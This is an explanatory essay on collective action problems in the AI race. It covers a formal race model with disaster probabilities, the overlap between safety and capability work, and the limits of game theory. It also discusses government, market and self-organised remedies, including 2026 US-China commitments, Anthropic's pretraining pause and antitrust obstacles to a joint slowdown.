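GCRI argues that near-term races could affect the long-term development of AI. For example, the chips and data centres that companies buy to compete over products can also train more general systems. Governments that have spent years hiding military AI from each other will find it hard to let inspectors into an AGI project. A race can also continue after its original reason is gone, as the American atomic bomb project did after Germany surrendered. But GCRI notes that institutions people build for today's problems could have lasting effects, so successful near-term cooperation could make later races safer.

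### A model of the race to build AI

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, presents an early formal model in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking precautions reduces a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

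A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

The calculation is simplest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. Gain and loss balance when s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that figure is 1 or more. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, their formulas give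 these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity usually make the race more dangerous. The risk falls as μ rises, because skill then matters more and a team gains less by skimping on safety. Surprisingly, the risk usually rises when teams know more about each other's capabilities or their own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to skimp on safety, and so does a leader who can see a rival close behind. But when μ and enmity are both low, a race in which everyone knows every team's capability can be safer than one in which teams know only their own. Adding teams can also reduce the risk if teams know only their own capability and μ is high, because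 a weak team that skimps on safety is then less likely to win.

These percentages aren't forecasts, because the model is simplified. It has one finishing line and one winner, only the winner can cause a disaster, and every team feels the same enmity towards every other. In practice, several companies' systems can cause harm at once. The model is still useful for showing which conditions, such as enmity, make a race worse. In 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to AGI first. Such a promise lowers enmity if rivals believe it, but this one left OpenAI to judge which projects qualified.

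Armstrong and colleagues also take the number of teams as given. Economists can instead study which teams would enter by treating the race as an all-pay contest, in which every team pays for its research but only the winner gets the prize. Suppose each team wants the best possible chance of winning, as long as it doesn't expect to lose money. The strongest team can then spend so much that weaker teams would expect to lose money by entering, so they stay out. If the strongest team wants profit instead, it spends less, and a rival may enter. A second prize, such as income from a useful system that falls short of AGI, leads teams to spend more.

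This suggests that only a few developers will compete at the frontier, which would make them easier for governments to watch. GCRI counted 72 AGI projects in 2020, but most of them probably couldn't have paid for a serious attempt. A small field can still be dangerous. In the table, the chance of disaster is 42% when two teams are bitter rivals and know each other's strength.

### Sharing safety without sharing capability

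Armstrong and colleagues find that information can make a race more dangerous, whereas Askell and colleagues recommend openness because it builds trust. These positions are compatible because they concern different kinds of information. A company may hurry if it learns how close its rival is to a breakthrough, but it may slow down if it learns that the rival is testing carefully. The best verification would therefore show what developers do about safety and reveal little about their progress.

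That is hard to arrange, because a safety test often reveals what a model can do. Blomquist and colleagues describe a similar problem in research, the "safety-capability paradox". Better methods for understanding a model's inner workings, for instance, help people supervise it but may also help them build a more powerful one. Work to make models more reliable also improves their performance. A government may keep such advances secret from rivals, even though sharing them would make everyone safer. Companies can also exploit the overlap by describing ordinary product improvements as safety work.

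Other safety work is much easier to separate. Blomquist and colleagues list tools that detect harmful content, testing protocols, incident response plans, shutdown mechanisms and access controls. Rivals could start by sharing these, since doing so reveals little sensitive information. Sharing research that is harder to separate may require trusted intermediaries, or agreements to disclose a method's principles while protecting the sensitive details.

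Blomquist and colleagues acknowledge that calling AI safety a global public good also has political drawbacks. If safety is everyone's responsibility, the few companies and states that build the most powerful systems may find it easier to avoid theirs. They also warn that poorer countries may see safety rules as a barrier to their own development, as many did with limits on emissions.

### What simple games leave out

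A critic can object that nobody in AI knows the payoffs. Developers disagree about how dangerous their systems are, so they may not believe they are in the same game. Suppose B thinks a lone rusher gets 2, while A is more optimistic and thinks it gets 4. A will rush whatever B does. If B knows this, it will rush too, although it would have been careful with a partner who shared its view. Companies can also cut safety unintentionally if they fail to foresee the results of spending too little on it. Askell and colleagues concede this, and add that real cooperation comes in degrees and that it may be unclear whether a company has kept an agreement.

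Domestic politics is a more serious omission. A game treats the United States or China as one player with fixed aims, but presidents, legislatures, armed forces and companies want different things, and an election can change which prevails. Preferences can also shift without an election, as Trump's did within two months in 2026. A treaty that suits both governments when they sign it may therefore fail later, even if neither side has cheated and the technology hasn't changed.

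Simple games also tend to underestimate how well people cooperate. The standard theory assumes that players know every option and every result and always choose what is best for themselves. According to Ostrom, the theory works well for competitive markets but badly for many social dilemmas. In laboratory experiments, anonymous people who couldn't communicate took too much from a shared resource. When the experimenters let them talk, they took less and earned more together, although game theory predicted that talking would make no difference. Rival states have more to lose than laboratory volunteers, and they have reasons to lie, so the result gives only modest grounds for hope.

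The games are still useful for checking a proposal. Anyone who suggests a pause or a treaty should be able to say what a developer gains by breaking it, what a developer loses by complying when others don't, and how each side would know what the other was doing. But the games are a poor basis for predicting whether governments will cooperate, because that depends on beliefs and politics that the modeler assumes when setting the payoffs.

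## Can governments, markets or self-organised communities solve the problem?

According to GCRI, social scientists have found three main remedies for collective action problems: government regulation, private markets and community self-organising, in which participants make and enforce their own rules. All three change what a developer gains or loses by being careful, but they differ in who rewards care and punishes carelessness.

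### Government: rules that bind rivals too

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of the companies that build the most capable AI signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They wrote that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. A law can relieve that pressure within a country. If every developer must test its models for three months, a careful company no longer loses customers to a domestic rival that skips the tests. Regulation therefore suits prisoner's dilemmas. It also suits cases where a product harms people who never bought it and so have no influence as customers.

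Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wants such a law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators who work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. Amodei would also limit how soon companies may use a new model to build better ones, and let the government block models that are too dangerous. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a response from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) expects disputes over which models are too dangerous, because the science of risk assessment is so immature. He still prefers a government veto to trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work.

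The US government can act forcefully. Parekh (2026) reports in *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* that in June 2026 it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's. In September it chose a voluntary approach. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI). Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and leaves room for later laws. President Trump called it "morally binding", but a company that broke it would face no legal penalty, only embarrassment and perhaps a stricter law later.

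Even a strict national law has limited reach abroad. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a US law held them back for longer than that, Chinese developers could take the lead, and the law would no longer cover the most capable systems. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, so he considers an agreement with China probably necessary. Export controls on chips give the US government some influence abroad, but they limit foreign developers' computing power without making those developers use it more carefully.

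### What the United States and China have agreed

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, discussed limits on AI in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). They got further during Xi's visit to Washington in September. The White House recorded the results in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).

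Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). His spoken account is a weaker record than the September fact sheet.

| 2026 | Commitment | Source of the commitment | What remains unclear |
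|---|---|---|---|
| September | A regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI | Written: White House fact sheet | What the dialogue could decide |
| September | A communication channel for AI incidents | Written: White House fact sheet | What counts as an incident, and what each side would tell the other |
| November | Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | Reported: Bessent's interview | How it would work |

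*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out gaps in the plan for the channel, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained the military understanding. Even the written commitments appear in one government's account of a summit, which is much weaker than a treaty. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, also set a limit on them, writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

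Collective action theory suggests the channel will be the easier commitment to keep. Neither country wants to mistake the other's accident for an attack, so their interests mostly align. A promise to keep humans in military decisions is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, because an army that secretly automated its decisions might react faster than its enemy. Inspectors would also struggle to check the promise, since the same weapon can work with or without a person approving each strike.

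### Markets: when safety pays

Markets reward safety when buyers can recognise it and would suffer from its absence. For example, a bank that wants to keep customer data private has good reason to pay more for a secure AI system. Officials don't have to design the reward, and companies can compete to provide safety most cheaply. Markets therefore suit problems in which the harm falls mainly on the customer.

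Markets work less well when the seller knows much more than the buyer. If a bank can't tell a thoroughly tested model from a hastily tested one, it won't pay extra for the tests, and the company that ran them earns less than the one that didn't. Independent certificates can help if buyers trust the issuer, but they don't solve the problem of harm to third parties. A customer may knowingly choose a cheap model that is easy to misuse for cyberattacks, because the victims will be other people.

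Liability law can make a company pay for such harm, but only up to what the company owns. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $10 billion because it can't lose more than $1 trillion. Spending $20 billion to remove the risk would therefore benefit society but lose the company money. Victims would also have to prove which system caused the damage.

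Insurers can charge careful companies less and demand inspections before selling a policy. They set prices most confidently when they have long records of past losses, as with car accidents. No such record exists for AI catastrophes, and insurers, like the companies they cover, can go bankrupt.

Investors are no better placed to price the worst outcomes. In a draft prospectus that Reuters obtained in September 2026, Anthropic warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and also described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. The company has since sold shares to the public. Refusing to buy them would not protect an investor from a global catastrophe, so the danger to humanity gives investors little financial reason to stay away.

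Competition for workers may be more effective. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies become more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this. He calls this a "Race to the Top". The mechanism is plausible where skilled people are scarce, but the evidence is Amodei's account of his own company. Such competition probably works better for published policies than for precautions that outsiders can't see.

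Facial recognition is a documented case of pressure on competing companies. GCRI's *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (2021) describes how nonprofit groups researched police use of the technology and campaigned against it, which encouraged activism by the companies' workers and investors. Public pressure grew during the 2020 protests against racism and police brutality, and several rival AI companies changed their practices. The police were the customers and the people the software misidentified were third parties, so the market had given the companies little reason to change. Researchers had to supply the missing information, and protesters had to give the companies a reason to act on it. The success was partial, since American police forces kept buying such systems.

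### Self-organising: Ostrom's conditions

In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that people who share a pasture will ruin it, because each herder gets the whole benefit of adding an animal but bears only part of the damage. Many readers concluded that only private ownership or state control could save a shared resource. Elinor Ostrom showed that communities can also do this themselves. Hardin had described a pasture open to everybody, whereas many real communities limit who may use a resource and make their own rules for it. Some irrigation systems, fisheries and alpine pastures have lasted for centuries under such rules.

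*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) sets out eight conditions that Ostrom found long-lasting communities tend to meet. The right-hand column below applies them to the leading AI companies as of early December 2026. The resource these companies share is time to make AI safe, because an advance by one puts pressure on all the others.

| Ostrom's condition | Leading AI companies |
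|---|---|
| It is clear who belongs and what they share | Partly met: the accord has six American signatories, but no Chinese developer |
| Rules fit local conditions, and members contribute in line with what they take | Weak: a company that slows down pays for it, while everyone shares the benefit |
| Most people affected by the rules can help to change them | Weak: companies can, but the public has no direct say |
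| Monitors are members or answer to them | Begun: Anthropic has let in outside evaluators, and the accord encourages others to |
| Penalties rise with the seriousness of the offence | Missing: the accord is only "morally binding" |
| Members can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | No sign of a shared forum |
| Governments let members organise themselves | In doubt: the White House favours self-policing, but customers have sued |
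| Larger systems have several connected levels of rules | Barely begun: little connects company rules with the talks between governments |

AI companies have some of the advantages of a fishing village, since they are few, know one another and deal with each other repeatedly. But fishers who take too much eventually go hungry, whereas much of the harm from careless AI would fall on outsiders. The most serious gap is the lack of penalties. Amodei has likened evaluators inside AI companies to the supervisors who monitor banks. Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that banking regulators have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. Members of the villages Ostrom studied could sometimes punish one another without a state, but AI companies have not given each other that power.

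### Anthropic slows down alone

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The delay is at least six weeks, from November to January. He explained that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its makers intend) and the security of its weights (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He said no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

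In the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The figure is small partly because Anthropic's other research continues. It also covers only lost speed, so the delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses the six weeks to protect the model from theft or to find a fault before training starts.

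Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on improving AI capabilities, which it calls an experiment. Amodei suggests that legislation require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The difference may be a rough sign of the collective action problem, since a company can accept a longer wait if its rivals must wait too.

Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait, if kept up as AI takes over more of the research, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the longer wait by about two months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. They explain that researchers lose little by waiting because they can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets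 of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their broad agreement isn't independent confirmation.

Critics want much more. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the AI race to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon and argues that the driver must stop, not just slow down a little. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it gives some reason to doubt that a company must lose investors' support whenever it delays.

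### The antitrust obstacle

Companies might slow down for longer if they could promise to do so together. Such a promise may be illegal in the United States, where competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict supply. On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and by that night the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed.

Six days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that statements by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Customers lose if sellers agree to hold back better products, as they do with price-fixing, but that doesn't settle whether public statements of support amount to an agreement.

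It is legally safest for each company to decide on its own whether to slow down, but one that does can't count on its rivals to follow. A conditional promise ("we will wait if you wait") would deal with that problem, but it looks much more like an agreement the law forbids. Fear of lawsuits may also discourage companies from discussing less controversial matters, such as a common safety test.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI said that safety work need not wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published experts' views on the issue. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, who could specify which kinds of cooperation are acceptable without giving companies a general licence to limit competition. Guidance would probably help more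 with shared tests than with a joint slowdown. A law that sets the same waiting period for everyone would be a safer way to slow down, because companies would be following a legal requirement rather than an agreement among themselves.

### Why GCRI recommends a mix

De Neufville and Baum conclude that no single kind of solution can deal with every collective action problem in AI, and they prefer a mix that works in different ways and at different scales. The events of 2026 support them, because each approach lacked something that another could supply. Anthropic's evaluators can see inside a company but have no power to punish it. Governments have that power, but they need people who understand what happens inside companies. Buyers and insurers could reward companies for good inspection results if they were allowed to see the results.

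A mix can still be too weak. The White House Accord already combines government, companies and outside evaluators, but it gives none of them the power to impose penalties. GCRI's advice would be more useful if it said which parts a mix can't do without. At least one part must penalise broken promises, and another must be able to detect them.

Detection depends on what GCRI calls developers' transparency about their technology. Without it, regulators can't enforce a rule, customers can't choose the safer product and rivals can't tell whether a promise is being kept. Garrido-Merchán cites the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on how much they disclose. They scored worst on the data, labour and computing power used to build their models, which are some of the things outsiders most need to know about.

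News of a rival's progress can make a race more dangerous, so evaluators inside the companies may be better than full openness. They could confirm that a company had kept to a waiting period without revealing how capable its new model was.

### Two later studies of shared governance

Garrido-Merchán's taxonomy, published in June 2026, also distinguishes markets, states and communities, but examines communities much more closely. It sorts institutions by what they share (data, computing power, models, knowledge or energy) and by which of Ostrom's eight conditions they meet. He places ten common types of institution in the resulting grid of forty cells. One is the open collaboration that built BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, on a public supercomputer in France. He finds that the institutions most likely to last share more than one resource. A freely available model does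 little to spread power if only one company has the data and computers to make the next version.

The grid can show exactly what a self-organised group lacks, which GCRI's broader category can't. Penalties are among the weakest areas across the field, so the accord's main defect is common. But Garrido-Merchán describes his ratings as "a map, not a measurement", and most of his examples are groups that want to share something, so they offer less guidance on how to restrain competing companies.

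The other study, *In search of a global governance mechanism for Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), published in *Global Public Policy and Governance*, is about the failure of the United States, China and the European Union to cooperate on AI. It applies research on common-pool resources and on large-scale collective action to the design of global institutions.

Between countries, GCRI's three categories partly reduce to self-organisation. No world government can regulate the United States and China, and neither country can buy the other's restraint in an ordinary market. Their governments are therefore in much the same position as Ostrom's fishers, who had to make their own rules and enforce them on each other. The incident channel lets the two countries talk, and talking helped people cooperate in Ostrom's experiments. However, they have not yet agreed how to check each other's conduct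 or what would happen if one of them broke an agreement.
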